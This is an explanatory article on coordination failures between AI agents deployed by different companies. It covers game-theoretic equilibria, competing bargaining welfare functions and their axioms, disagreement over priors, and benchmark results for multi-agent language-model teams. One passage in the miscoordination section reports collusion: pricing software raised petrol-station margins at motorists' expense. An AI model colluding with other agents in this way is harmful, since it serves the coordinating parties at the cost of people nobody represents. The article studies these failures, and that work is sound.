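# Coordination Among AI Agents Deployed by Different Principals Without Agreed Norms

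## Agents, principals and the choice between equilibria

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. Suppose two companies each train an agent to negotiate for them, using their own data and methods, and deploy the agents without consulting each other. The two agents then negotiate a contract. Several deals would leave both companies better off than no deal, but the companies rank those deals differently, and each agent has learned its own rule for what to ask and what to accept. If the rules favour different deals, the talks can break down even though both companies wanted an agreement and neither agent has malfunctioned.

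*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) sets out the problem with a case of this kind. The paper belongs to cooperative AI, the branch of AI research that studies problems of cooperation, and borrows most of its concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In practice, such meetings are at an early stage. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents beginning to interact across organisational boundaries, in a market where deliberate coordination among several agents was still rare in mid-2026.

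### Payoffs, equilibria and norms

In game theory, a game consists of the parties, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each party under every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how well the outcome serves that party. A strategy can be a single choice, such as accepting an offer, or a lottery over several choices, called a mixed strategy. A trained agent's strategy is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything the agent has observed so far. Stastny and colleagues treat the principals as choosing the policies, and define a principal's payoff as the total reward it can expect over the encounter, with later rewards counting for less. In this model, the principals make their decisive choices during training, before either has seen the other's agent.

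A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, if no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they fail to agree on an outcome. In a contract negotiation, this usually means that the existing arrangement continues.

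An equilibrium is a property of a combination of strategies, so testing agents one at a time can miss coordination failures. Two agents can each play their part in an equilibrium correctly and still get the worst result in the game if those parts belong to different equilibria. Avoiding this requires some way to select the same equilibrium for both agents.

Agents often use a norm to choose between equilibria. In everyday use, a norm is a rule about acceptable behaviour, with some penalty for breaking it. The formal definition by Stastny and colleagues is similar. It specifies which policies comply, a test that each party applies to the history of play to detect departures, and the policies a party switches to if the test indicates one. If two agents face the same choice between plans B and S every day, "always play B, and keep playing B if the other agent strays" is a norm, and so is the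 same rule with S in place of B. Repeating a game does little to reduce the number of possible equilibria. According to a family of results called the folk theorems, patient parties in an endlessly repeated game can sustain almost any combination of payoffs that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, provided they punish departures.

### One cooperative outcome, or several

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known problem of cooperation, does not seriously raise this question of which equilibrium to choose. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

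| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each party gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium in a single round, although both parties would prefer (3, 3). Repeating the game can remove the temptation to defect, because a party that expects retaliation may prefer to cooperate. What counts as cooperation is clear in this game, so two developers who have never spoken can both train their agents to cooperate and expect them to succeed. Stastny and colleagues point out that research on cooperation among learning agents had mostly used games of this sort, with one salient cooperative outcome.

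They focus on coordination problems, which are games with several Pareto-optimal equilibria where the parties benefit only if they aim at the same one. In each of their three small examples, each agent chooses B or S.

| Game | Both play B | Both play S | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric bargaining problem | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

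The letters come from a textbook story about two people who want to go to a concert together, one preferring Bach and the other Stravinsky. In all of these games, neither player is tempted to deviate, because once one has chosen a concert, the other gets nothing by going elsewhere.

In pure coordination, the principals do not care which equilibrium they reach. They can still fail to coordinate, for instance because a message gets garbled, but neither side has a reason to resist the other's suggestion. A bargaining problem is a coordination problem in which both principals want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria.

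The middle game still has a good solution. Both agents can watch the same fair coin and play B on heads and S on tails. Once the coin has landed, each agent does best to follow it if it expects the other to follow, so the arrangement holds without outside enforcement. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. The agents never mismatch, and each principal's expected payoff is 2.5. A 60:40 coin would avoid mismatches equally well, but it would favour one principal. Because the game is symmetric, with every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b) having a counterpart (b, a), any argument for favouring one principal works equally well for the other.

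Both agents need to see the same coin. If each randomises privately, then in the symmetric equilibrium each plays its favourite with probability 3/5. They mismatch 13 times in 25 and earn 1.2 each on average, less than the 2 that either would get by giving way altogether. Each agent also needs to expect the other to act on the coin, because the equilibria in which both ignore it still exist. Even this easy bargaining problem therefore requires some understanding in advance.

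### The running example

The asymmetric game in the last row is the smallest case that shows the full difficulty. Two companies' agents must pick the same plan for a joint project. Plan B gives the first company 4 and the second 1. Plan S gives each company 2. If the agents pick different plans, the project fails and both companies get 0, the disagreement point.

Both plans are equilibria. The second company prefers S to B, but if its agent alone switched from B to S, the company would get nothing. Both plans are also Pareto-optimal, since moving from B to S would lower the first company's payoff by 2, and moving from S to B would lower the second company's by 1.

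B creates the larger total, 5 against 4, while S divides the proceeds equally and leaves the worse-off company with 2 instead of 1. A fair coin between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which is a smaller total than B offers and a less equal division than S. The argument that settled the symmetric game does not apply here, because no plan pays (1, 4) and swapping the parties changes the problem. There is also no longer a special reason for the coin to be fair. If it selects B with probability p, the companies expect 2 + 2p and 2 − p, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is Pareto-optimal. Choosing p therefore reopens the original dispute. Cash payments between the companies, where possible, would have a similar effect, because the two could adopt B and share the 5 but would then have to agree on the shares. Welfare functions, which combine the parties' payoffs into one score, provide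 principles for making such choices, but different functions give different answers for this game.

Suppose then that neither agent has any firm expectation about which plan the other will pick. Besides the two plans, the game has a third equilibrium, in which both agents randomise. Let the first company's agent play B with probability p and the second company's agent play B with probability q. The first company expects 4q from playing B and 2(1 − q) from playing S, and its agent will randomise only if the two are equal:

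4q = 2(1 − q), so q = 1/3.

The second company expects p from playing B and 2(1 − p) from playing S:

p = 2(1 − p), so p = 2/3.

Each agent is thus more likely to choose the plan its own company prefers. Both choose B with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and both choose S with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so they choose different plans with probability 5/9. The first company's expected payoff is 2/9 × 4 + 2/9 × 2 = 4/3, and the second company's is 2/9 × 1 + 2/9 × 2 = 2/3. Both companies would do better if the agents coordinated on either plan, since the first company gets 2 under S and the second gets 1 under B, the plans they like less.

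The outcome is worse if the first company has trained its agent always to play B and the second has trained its agent always to play S, because the agents then mismatch every time and earn nothing. Either company would gain if its agent switched, so this is not an equilibrium. But an agent that has learned only one rule cannot switch, and if both companies retrain their agents at the same time, the agents will still mismatch, with the first playing S and the second playing B.

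### Why faithful agents do not remove the problem

Failures like these can occur even when every agent serves its principal faithfully. Much of AI safety research deals with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its principal intends. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes alignment as a "vertical" coordination problem, between a principal and its machine, and contrasts it with the "horizontal" problems that arise among several principals whose preferences all count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal ones. In the running example, the payoffs already belong to the companies, so two perfectly faithful agents face the same payoff table that the companies would face themselves.

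*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formalises this distinction. Its delegation games have two payoff tables over the same choices, one for the agents and one for the principals, which makes it possible to measure control (whether each agent acts as its principal would want) separately from cooperation (whether the agents do well together). In one example, two driverless cars choose between an autobahn, worth 6 to each car, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both take the same route, each car loses 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront to congestion. The autobahn is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both cars take it and get 3, although they could average 4 by taking turns. If the passengers value the routes as the cars do, each car has still acted as its own passenger would want.

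The loss can be far greater than that. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when both agents share their principals' preferences exactly and pursue them flawlessly, the only equilibrium of a two-agent, two-action game can lose nearly the whole difference between the best and worst conceivable average payoffs. That result concerns games with a single equilibrium, where the problem is the temptation to defect. They add that making the agents' preferences similar to one another does not solve the problem either, and their simplest illustration is the selection of an equilibrium. They also show that when the agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and perfectly able to cooperate, the outcome is guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal for the principals. In the running example, however, (4, 1) and (2, 2) are both Pareto-optimal, so this result does not settle which one the agents will reach.

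Current language-model agents run into horizontal problems. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five frontier models in 77 scenarios, comparing a single coordinator that served all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked for a queue of jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64% of the best achievable value, compared with 30% for teams whose agents could message one another and 7% for teams without a message channel. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2% in the same order.

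These figures don't cleanly measure disagreement over norms, because many agents in the larger teams never acted. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share that did anything fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. A second environment is more relevant because it tested the effect of a common rule. Four agents shared the machines that test code before a release deadline, and there wasn't time to test every change. Teams delivered 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, against 92% and 93% for the coordinators. When Paliskara and colleagues told all the agents the release manager's order of priority and added a lead agent that dropped the lowest-priority item, the teams rose to 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the order of priority alone. However, a release manager has authority over everyone in the queue, and two independent companies have no such person.

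### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures between AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether their cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination occurs when agents fail to cooperate despite having the same objective. The paper uses "conflict" for any outcome that falls short of Pareto-optimality when the agents' objectives partly agree and partly differ, which includes wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically at the expense of somebody outside the arrangement.

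A small experiment on driving conventions illustrates miscoordination. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Either convention is safe when everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

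Agents with the same objective can coordinate easily if they can communicate. One announces what it will do and the others follow, since none has a reason to lie or hold out. In a bargaining problem, each agent wants to be the one that makes the announcement. The first company's agent would like to announce B and the second company's agent would like to announce S, and if both announce at once, they still haven't agreed on which to choose. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to recede as AI systems become more capable, but warn that greater capability may make conflict worse.

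By their definitions, a mismatch in the running example is a conflict, because the companies' interests differ in part and (0, 0) is worse for both than either plan. This holds even though neither company gains by hurting the other. Hammond and colleagues also allow for miscoordination when interests are nearly identical, as with two cars on the same road that have so much to lose from a crash that the gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre hardly matters. The companies' interests are not that closely aligned. For the first company, the difference between the two plans is 2, and so is the difference between its less favoured plan and a mismatch. For the second company, both differences are 1. The choice of plan therefore matters as much to each company as getting its less favoured plan instead of nothing.

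Collusion shows that judging an outcome only by the payoffs of the coordinating parties can miss harm to others. Hammond and colleagues report that when German petrol stations took up adaptive pricing software from 2017, margins rose by 28% in duopolies. The stations gained, and two pricing agents that settled quickly on high prices would have solved their own coordination problem, but no agent represented the motorists who paid those prices.

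## Welfare functions and disagreement about fair outcomes

An agent built on a welfare function aims for the outcome with the best combined score. Stastny and colleagues list four common welfare functions. All four are impartial, yet in the running example they lead to three different choices.

### Four rules

Let V₁ and V₂ be the two parties' payoffs from an outcome, and d₁ and d₂ their payoffs at the disagreement point. Party i's gain is Vᵢ − dᵢ. In the running example the disagreement point is (0, 0), so each party's gain equals its payoff.

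The utilitarian rule maximises the total, V₁ + V₂. Stastny and colleagues trace it to the economist John Harsanyi, who derived it in 1955. He assumed that each individual ranks risky prospects by expected utility (the average of the payoffs, weighted by their probabilities), that the group does the same, and that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. Under these assumptions, the group must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' payoffs. The theorem does not specify the weights. Making them equal requires a further assumption that everyone counts equally, as *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* explains.

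The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, min(V₁ − d₁, V₂ − d₂). It goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977).

The Nash rule maximises the product of the gains, (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂). In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) listed conditions that an agreement between two equally skilled bargainers should meet, and proved that only this rule meets them all.

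The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule compares each party's gain with the most it could have hoped for. Let m₁ be the highest payoff the first party could get without pushing the second below its disagreement payoff, and define m₂ in the same way. The rule maximises the smaller of the two fractions

(V₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) and (V₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂),

which usually means making them equal. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived it from a different list of conditions.

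The table gives each rule's score for the two plans and for a fair coin toss between them.

| Rule | Plan B (4, 1) | Plan S (2, 2) | Coin toss (3, 1.5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | B |
| Egalitarian | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | S |
| Nash | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Coin toss |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Coin toss |

No other lottery does better under any of the rules. As before, a coin that selects B with probability p gives the companies 2 + 2p and 2 − p on average. The total is 4 + p, so the utilitarian rule sets p = 1. The smaller payoff is 2 − p, so the egalitarian rule sets p = 0. The Nash product is

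(2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p²,

which peaks where 2 − 4p = 0, at p = 1/2. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the best the companies could hope for is 4 and 2, so

(2 + 2p)/4 = (2 − p)/2,

and again p = 1/2. Each company then gets three quarters of its best possible payoff. Without a shared coin, both of these rules score the two plans equally and give the agents no guidance.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules often give different outcomes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of dividing a pie between two agents. One is risk-neutral and values a share x at x. The other is risk-averse and values the remaining share at √(1 − x). The Nash rule maximises x√(1 − x) and gives the risk-neutral agent two thirds of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets x = √(1 − x) and gives that agent 0.618 of the pie. The egalitarian rule gives the same division because each agent's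 best possible payoff is 1. The utilitarian rule would give the risk-neutral agent three quarters. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gets the same Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky figures for an imagined tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country.

### The axioms that divide them

Economists compare such rules by their axioms, the conditions a rule meets in every bargaining problem. Two of the five axioms cause little argument. Pareto optimality requires that no other feasible outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off, and impartiality requires the score to stay the same when the parties swap places. The other three are harder to accept together.

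Invariance to the units of payoff means that multiplying one party's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, should not change which outcome the rule selects.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that if the parties lose some options they were not going to choose, their choice should stay the same. Nash argued that two people who would choose a bargain from a long list should also be willing to agree to consider only a shorter list that contains it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates this axiom. Suppose the companies run many joint projects, and plan S depends on a supplier who can handle at most half of them, so p cannot fall below 1/2. The Nash rule still selects p = 1/2. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the second company's best possible payoff has fallen from 2 to 1.5, so the equation becomes (2 + 2p)/4 = (2 − p)/1.5. This gives p = 5/7 and payoffs of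 about 3.43 and 1.29, which leaves the second company worse off because it lost options that neither company was going to use.

Resource monotonicity requires that nobody end up worse off when an outcome becomes more valuable. The Nash rule violates it. Suppose plan B gave the second company 1.4 instead of 1. The product (2 + 2p)(2 − 0.6p) would then rise until p = 1, so the Nash rule would select B outright and the second company would get 1.4, down from 1.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give the companies 3.25 and 1.625, a gain for both. The utilitarian rule also violates monotonicity. If plan S gave the second company 3.5, S would have the larger total, and the first company would drop from 4 to 2.

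Stastny and colleagues say the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies resource monotonicity, but Kıbrıs shows that it meets only a weaker condition, individual monotonicity. Under this condition, new options must not hurt a party if they leave the other party's best possible payoff unchanged. If we reverse the supplier example, so that the supplier expands and can handle every project, the first company's payoff falls from 3.43 to 3 even though every earlier option remains.

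The egalitarian rule meets the full resource-monotonicity condition, but it can leave gains unused. With the supplier limit in place, Kalai's version gives each company 1.5, even though the first could have had 3 without reducing the second's share. In general it guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, meaning that no alternative is better for both parties. Stastny and colleagues also require the outcome to be Pareto-optimal, which restores (3, 1.5). But when the supplier expands, this amended rule moves to (2, 2) and the first company loses 1, so the rule is no longer resource-monotonic.

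The table assumes that the parties can use lotteries and can discard payoff.

| Axiom | Utilitarian | Egalitarian (Kalai's version) | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Weak form only | Yes | Yes |
| Impartiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance to units | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | No | Yes |
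| Resource monotonicity | No | Yes | No | No |

The Nash rule is the only one that meets the first four axioms. To prove this, we rescale the payoffs so that the outcome with the highest product becomes (1, 1). Every other available outcome then has a total of at most 2, because a lottery between (1, 1) and an outcome with a larger total could produce a product above 1. We then add outcomes until the set is symmetric, keeping every total at or below 2. In this larger set, Pareto optimality and impartiality require (1, 1). Removing the added outcomes must not change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the choice in the original problem.

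Kalai and Smorodinsky proved the matching result for their rule, replacing independence with individual monotonicity. No rule can therefore satisfy both of these axioms along with the first three. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explores partial compromises between the two.

### Whether the payoffs share a unit

In the running example, invariance to units matters more than the dispute between independence and monotonicity. Doubling the second company's payoffs makes the game symmetric, with B giving (4, 2) and S giving (2, 4). Any rule that satisfies Pareto optimality and impartiality must then choose the fair coin, and if it also satisfies invariance, it must choose the fair coin with the original payoffs too. With the doubled payoffs, even the egalitarian rule chooses the fair coin, and the utilitarian rule is indifferent because every lottery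 totals 6. All the disagreement in the example comes from treating one unit for the first company as worth the same as one unit for the second.

Whether that is legitimate depends on what the numbers represent. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a split over this question at the core of bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules assume that payoffs only encode a party's own preferences, on an arbitrary scale. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules require payoffs to measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, separates comparisons aimed at a large total from those aimed at fair shares, and accepts an outcome only if some choice of scales satisfies both. The coin toss meets this test because, on the doubled numbers, it gives each company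 3 and no outcome has a larger total.

Two agents that have never met also have a practical reason to care whether a rule depends on the units of payoff, since neither can easily check the payoffs the other reports. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, the candidate country wants a high tariff t and the EU a low one, with payoffs t and 1 − t. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all set the tariff at 1/2. If the EU doubles its stated payoffs, the first two rules still give 1/2, but the egalitarian rule gives 2/3, which is worse for the EU, and the utilitarian rule sets the tariff at zero. A party can therefore gain by overstating its payoffs under the utilitarian rule or understating them under the egalitarian rule. Scale-invariant rules such as Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky remove both incentives, though Kıbrıs shows that a party can still gain under them by acting less risk-averse than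 it is.

Cash payments can remove the conflict between the rules. If the payoffs are sums of money and the companies adopt B, then under the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules the first company would pay the other 1.5, leaving each with 2.5. This outcome also satisfies the utilitarian rule, because the total is still 5. The agents would need authority to make the payment and would have to agree on the disagreement point.

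### Normative disagreement and norms

According to Stastny and colleagues, normative disagreement occurs when principals independently train their agents on inconsistent welfare functions. For example, if the first company's agent is utilitarian and the second's is egalitarian, one plays B, the other plays S, and both companies get nothing.

The paper notes that the degree of disagreement varies between games and illustrates this with the gap between the highest utilitarian score and the highest egalitarian score. This gap is a poor measure because the two scores are on different scales. In the symmetric game with payoffs (3, 2) and (2, 3), the gap is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, even though the fair coin is optimal under both rules. A more informative measure is how far each rule's score falls under the other rule's choice. In the running example, moving from B to S lowers the utilitarian score from 5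 to 4, and moving from S to B lowers the egalitarian score from 2 to 1.

A welfare function ranks outcomes, but an agent also needs to know how to behave from one round to the next. A norm specifies this with its accepted policies, its test for departures and its punishment policies. A policy complies with the norm if it acts like an accepted policy whenever the test detects no departure and like a punishment policy whenever it detects one. For the norm to be an equilibrium, the punishments must leave an agent worse off than if it had complied.

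Principals can agree on the welfare function and still choose incompatible norms. Suppose both companies adopt the Nash rule for a long series of projects and have no shared coin. Alternating between B and S gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which is as good as using the coin. But one agent may start with B and the other with S, and then they mismatch in every round. Each agent's test may also report a violation when the other is faithfully following its own norm, and the resulting punishments would prolong the failure.

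### Should reasonable principals be expected to disagree?

Stastny and colleagues argue that principals may reasonably disagree about which welfare function is fair. The incompatible axioms support this, since any rule must violate an axiom that someone has defended. Kıbrıs adds that an axiom can suit one application but not another. A rule meant to describe how negotiations go needs different tests from one meant to prescribe what an arbitrator should do.

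Research fields have settled on different defaults. Applied economists commonly assume the Nash rule. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), a machine-learning paper, follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky approach of equalising relative improvements. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports that several well-known studies of cooperation among learning agents implicitly used the utilitarian rule. A developer who adopts a standard method may also adopt its welfare function without considering the alternatives.

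The axioms themselves are still in dispute. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, rejects both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules because of the way they treat coin tosses. An arbitrator who ranks prospects by expected utility must value a lottery at the average of its outcomes, so the lottery can't be better than all of them. The Nash rule breaks this requirement in the running example, where it gives the coin 4.5 and each plan 4. Peitler's alternative, relative utilitarianism, rescales each party's payoffs to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its best outcome and then adds them. In the running example this gives

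(2 + 2p)/4 + (2 − p)/2 = 1.5,

whatever p is. Two agents that followed this rule would consider B, S and every lottery equally good, and would still need some way to pick the same one.

Defenders of the coin flip reply that an equal chance is itself a form of fairness. Peitler attributes much of the coin flip's appeal to other things, such as people's liking for a visibly fair procedure and the protection a coin gives against a biased arbitrator. Those are good reasons for two companies that distrust each other to flip a coin, even if an ideal arbitrator wouldn't need to.

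Bargaining games offer a stronger argument for expecting principals to converge on the Nash rule. When two patient parties take turns making offers, and delay makes an agreement worth less to them, their equilibrium agreement approaches the Nash outcome. Kıbrıs also reports a game by the economist Eric van Damme in which each party declares a bargaining rule. If the two rules conflict, the set of outcomes shrinks so that neither party can get more than it asked for, and the parties apply their rules again. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to declare the Nash rule. But these results depend on the procedure, so principals who haven't agreed on one can't rely on them. Other economists have designed games whose equilibria give the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, and Peitler designs one for relative utilitarianism.

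Tests of language models provide some evidence about what agents do when nobody specifies a welfare function. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were one of four people dividing ten items and asked whether they found their share acceptable or, in some versions, would rather swap it. Microsoft's Phi-4 matched the most common human answer on 82% of the questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 60%, so they must have disagreed on at least a fifth of them. Both models are now old, but the gap shows that two developers' systems can judge the same shares differently.

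Other studies find more agreement between developers' models. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok models to allocate social budgets for Spain and Germany. All four departed from actual European spending in the same systematic way, and a model's country of origin did not reliably predict its preferences. But the shared leaning seems to depend on the task. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found that models had a strong utilitarian tendency that often produced severe inequality, and *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models put efficiency first unless told to be fair. In medical dilemmas, all 11 models in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) ranked justice above three other bioethical principles, and most often interpreted justice as equal distribution.

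If two companies use ordinary commercial models, their agents may therefore lean the same way on a given task, which makes accidental disagreement less likely than the theory alone suggests. But *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* also found that social persuasion and constraints on reasoning easily shifted the models' allocations. If one company's instructions frame a deal in terms of efficiency and the other's frame it in terms of fair shares, even two copies of the same model could adopt different rules.

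### Disagreement over beliefs

Agents with the same welfare function and the same way of carrying it out can still choose different plans if they disagree about the facts. Suppose both agents are utilitarian. Plan S yields a total of 4, while plan B yields 5 with a permit and nothing without one, so B has the higher expected total only if the probability of getting the permit is above 80%. If one agent estimates 90% from its company's data and the other estimates 70%, the first plays B and the second plays S.

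More data about permits might bring those two estimates together, but beliefs about the other agent are harder to align. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, calls this the prior selection problem. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it sees the evidence. The usual theory of games with private information assumes that all parties share a prior about what the others might know or want. Nothing guarantees that agents trained by different developers share one, and several priors may be equally reasonable.

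In Clifton's example, one agent, the Threatener, demands resources from another, the Target, and may or may not have committed itself to carrying out a threat if the Target refuses. Suppose the Target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. It should give in only if it thinks the probability that the commitment is real is above 20%. A committed Threatener makes the threat only if it expects the Target to give in. If it thinks the Target's estimate is 30% when it is really 10%, it makes the threat, the Target refuses, and the threat is carried out, which is the worst outcome for both. If they had a common prior, and knew it, a committed Threatener would see when the Target was going to refuse and would not make the threat. This would prevent the worst outcome but wouldn't make the result fair, since a Target that believed the threat would still give in.

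Experience may not correct such errors. Clifton points out in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* that several models of another agent can fit the same observations. For instance, if no one has ever called an agent's bluff, there is little evidence of what it would have done in response.

As one remedy, Clifton considers having the principals agree in advance on how their agents will form beliefs in high-stakes encounters. The principals could choose a standard for how well a belief fits the data that both agents have seen, and have both agents adopt the belief that fits best. Averaging the agents' reported probabilities would not work well, because the Target gains by understating how credible it finds the threat. A commenter on the post objected that principals able to coordinate this closely could deploy a single shared agent, so the problem arises only when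 agents do not know who their partner is. Another commenter replied that principals can settle only some things in advance, and that an agent may know a lot about its partner and still fail to coordinate with it.

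## Equilibria that no impartial welfare function would recommend

In the running example, plans B and S are each optimal under a recognised welfare function, but some equilibria are not optimal under any. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a more lopsided game, whose two plans are labelled X and Y here. As before, both companies get nothing if they choose different plans.

| Plan | First company | Second company | Total |
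|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Y | 1 | 11 | 12 |

Both plans are equilibria, and both are Pareto-optimal, since moving from Y to X would lower the second company's payoff by 1. But Stastny and colleagues call Y unreasonable. Its total payoff is lower than X's, the gap between the companies is wider, and the worse-off company gets less. They argue that no impartial welfare function would prefer it. The second company might still train its agent to insist on Y, for instance because it expects the first company to accept 1 rather than get nothing.

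### The swap test

Swapping the payoffs of Y gives (11, 1). An impartial function w must give (11, 1) the same score as (1, 11). Plan X pays more than (11, 1) to both companies, so any function whose score rises when both companies do better must put X above (11, 1), and therefore above Y:

w(15, 10) > w(11, 1) = w(1, 11).

The argument needs welfare functions that are impartial and also respect Pareto improvements. A function that scored outcomes by the size of the gap between the companies would be impartial and would rank Y first, but it would also rank some outcomes above others that are better for everyone.

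No plan pays (11, 1), so one might object that it should not affect the choice. Mariotti (1999) considers this objection in *Fair Bargains* and finds that his main result still holds if the test uses only available swapped outcomes. Here, the companies could reach (11, 1) by adopting X and throwing away 4 and 9, respectively.

The general form of the test is the Suppes–Sen grading principle. One outcome beats another if its payoffs can be rearranged among the parties so that everyone gets at least as much as in the other outcome and someone gets more. An outcome passes the test if no available outcome beats it.

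The philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed the idea for two people. In *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles* (Suppes, 1966), each person puts everything that could happen to either of them into a single ranking. For example, a man should rank a neighbour of equal economic status getting a thousand dollars above getting fifty himself. One outcome is more just than another if it is better position by position, either as it stands or after the two people's positions are swapped in one of the outcomes. The economist Amartya Sen extended the principle to any number of people in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970, expanded edition 2017). According to Mariotti, Sen also showed that Suppes's version could conflict with Pareto optimality. Sen fixed this by requiring that people who imagine themselves in someone else's position also take on that person's preferences.

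*On evaluating income distributions* (Saposnik, 1983) shows that the test can be applied more quickly by comparing the worst-off party in one outcome with the worst-off in the other, then the next worst-off, and so on. The smaller payoff is 10 in X and 1 in Y, and the larger is 15 in X and 11 in Y, so X is better in both comparisons. The paper also proves that every outcome that passes the test is Pareto-optimal, and that the reverse holds only when the set of attainable outcomes is symmetric in a certain sense. In a symmetric bargaining problem, swapping the parties' payoffs in any attainable outcome gives another attainable outcome. If an outcome were better than Y after a swap, the swapped version would therefore also be attainable, and it would be better than Y without any further swap. Unreasonable equilibria can therefore arise only in asymmetric problems.

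### What passing the test means

For a finite list of outcomes, an outcome passes exactly when some impartial ordering that respects Pareto improvements ranks it first. The argument about X and Y covers one direction, since it shows that a failing outcome always ranks below another. For the other direction, take an outcome that passes, with smaller payoff L\* and larger payoff H\*. Score every outcome, with smaller payoff L and larger payoff H, by

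w = min(L − L\*, H − H\*) + ε(L + H),

where ε is a small positive number. This score is impartial because it ignores who gets which payoff, and it rises whenever one company gains and the other does not lose. For the chosen outcome, the first term is 0. Every other available outcome either has the same two payoffs, and ties, or falls short on L or H, which makes its first term negative. Because the list is finite, we can make ε small enough that the second term never closes the gap, so the chosen outcome comes first.

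Svensson proved in 1980 that suitable orderings exist even with infinitely many parties, but later results reported in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) show that nobody can describe one explicitly.

In the running example, B gives payoffs of (4, 1) and S gives (2, 2). S has the higher minimum payoff and B has the higher maximum, so an impartial welfare function could recommend either.

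The test is easy to pass, however. A division of ten euros into 9.99 and 0.01 passes. So does each plan in the symmetric game with payoffs (3, 2) and (2, 3), because no other outcome gives anyone more than 3. By this standard, a company whose agent always insists on its own favourite plan is not unreasonable, although tossing a fair coin to choose the plan would give each company 2.5 on average. The utilitarian rule ranks the coin and the two plans equally, and a function that gave extra weight to the larger payoff would rank either plan above the coin. Stastny and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they say that every impartial welfare function recommends the coin in that game.

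Suppes saw this weakness in his own theory. He constructed a game in which following the theory gives one player the best of seven prizes and the other the worst, while the ordinary equilibrium gives them the third and fourth best. He thought the equilibrium looked fairer.

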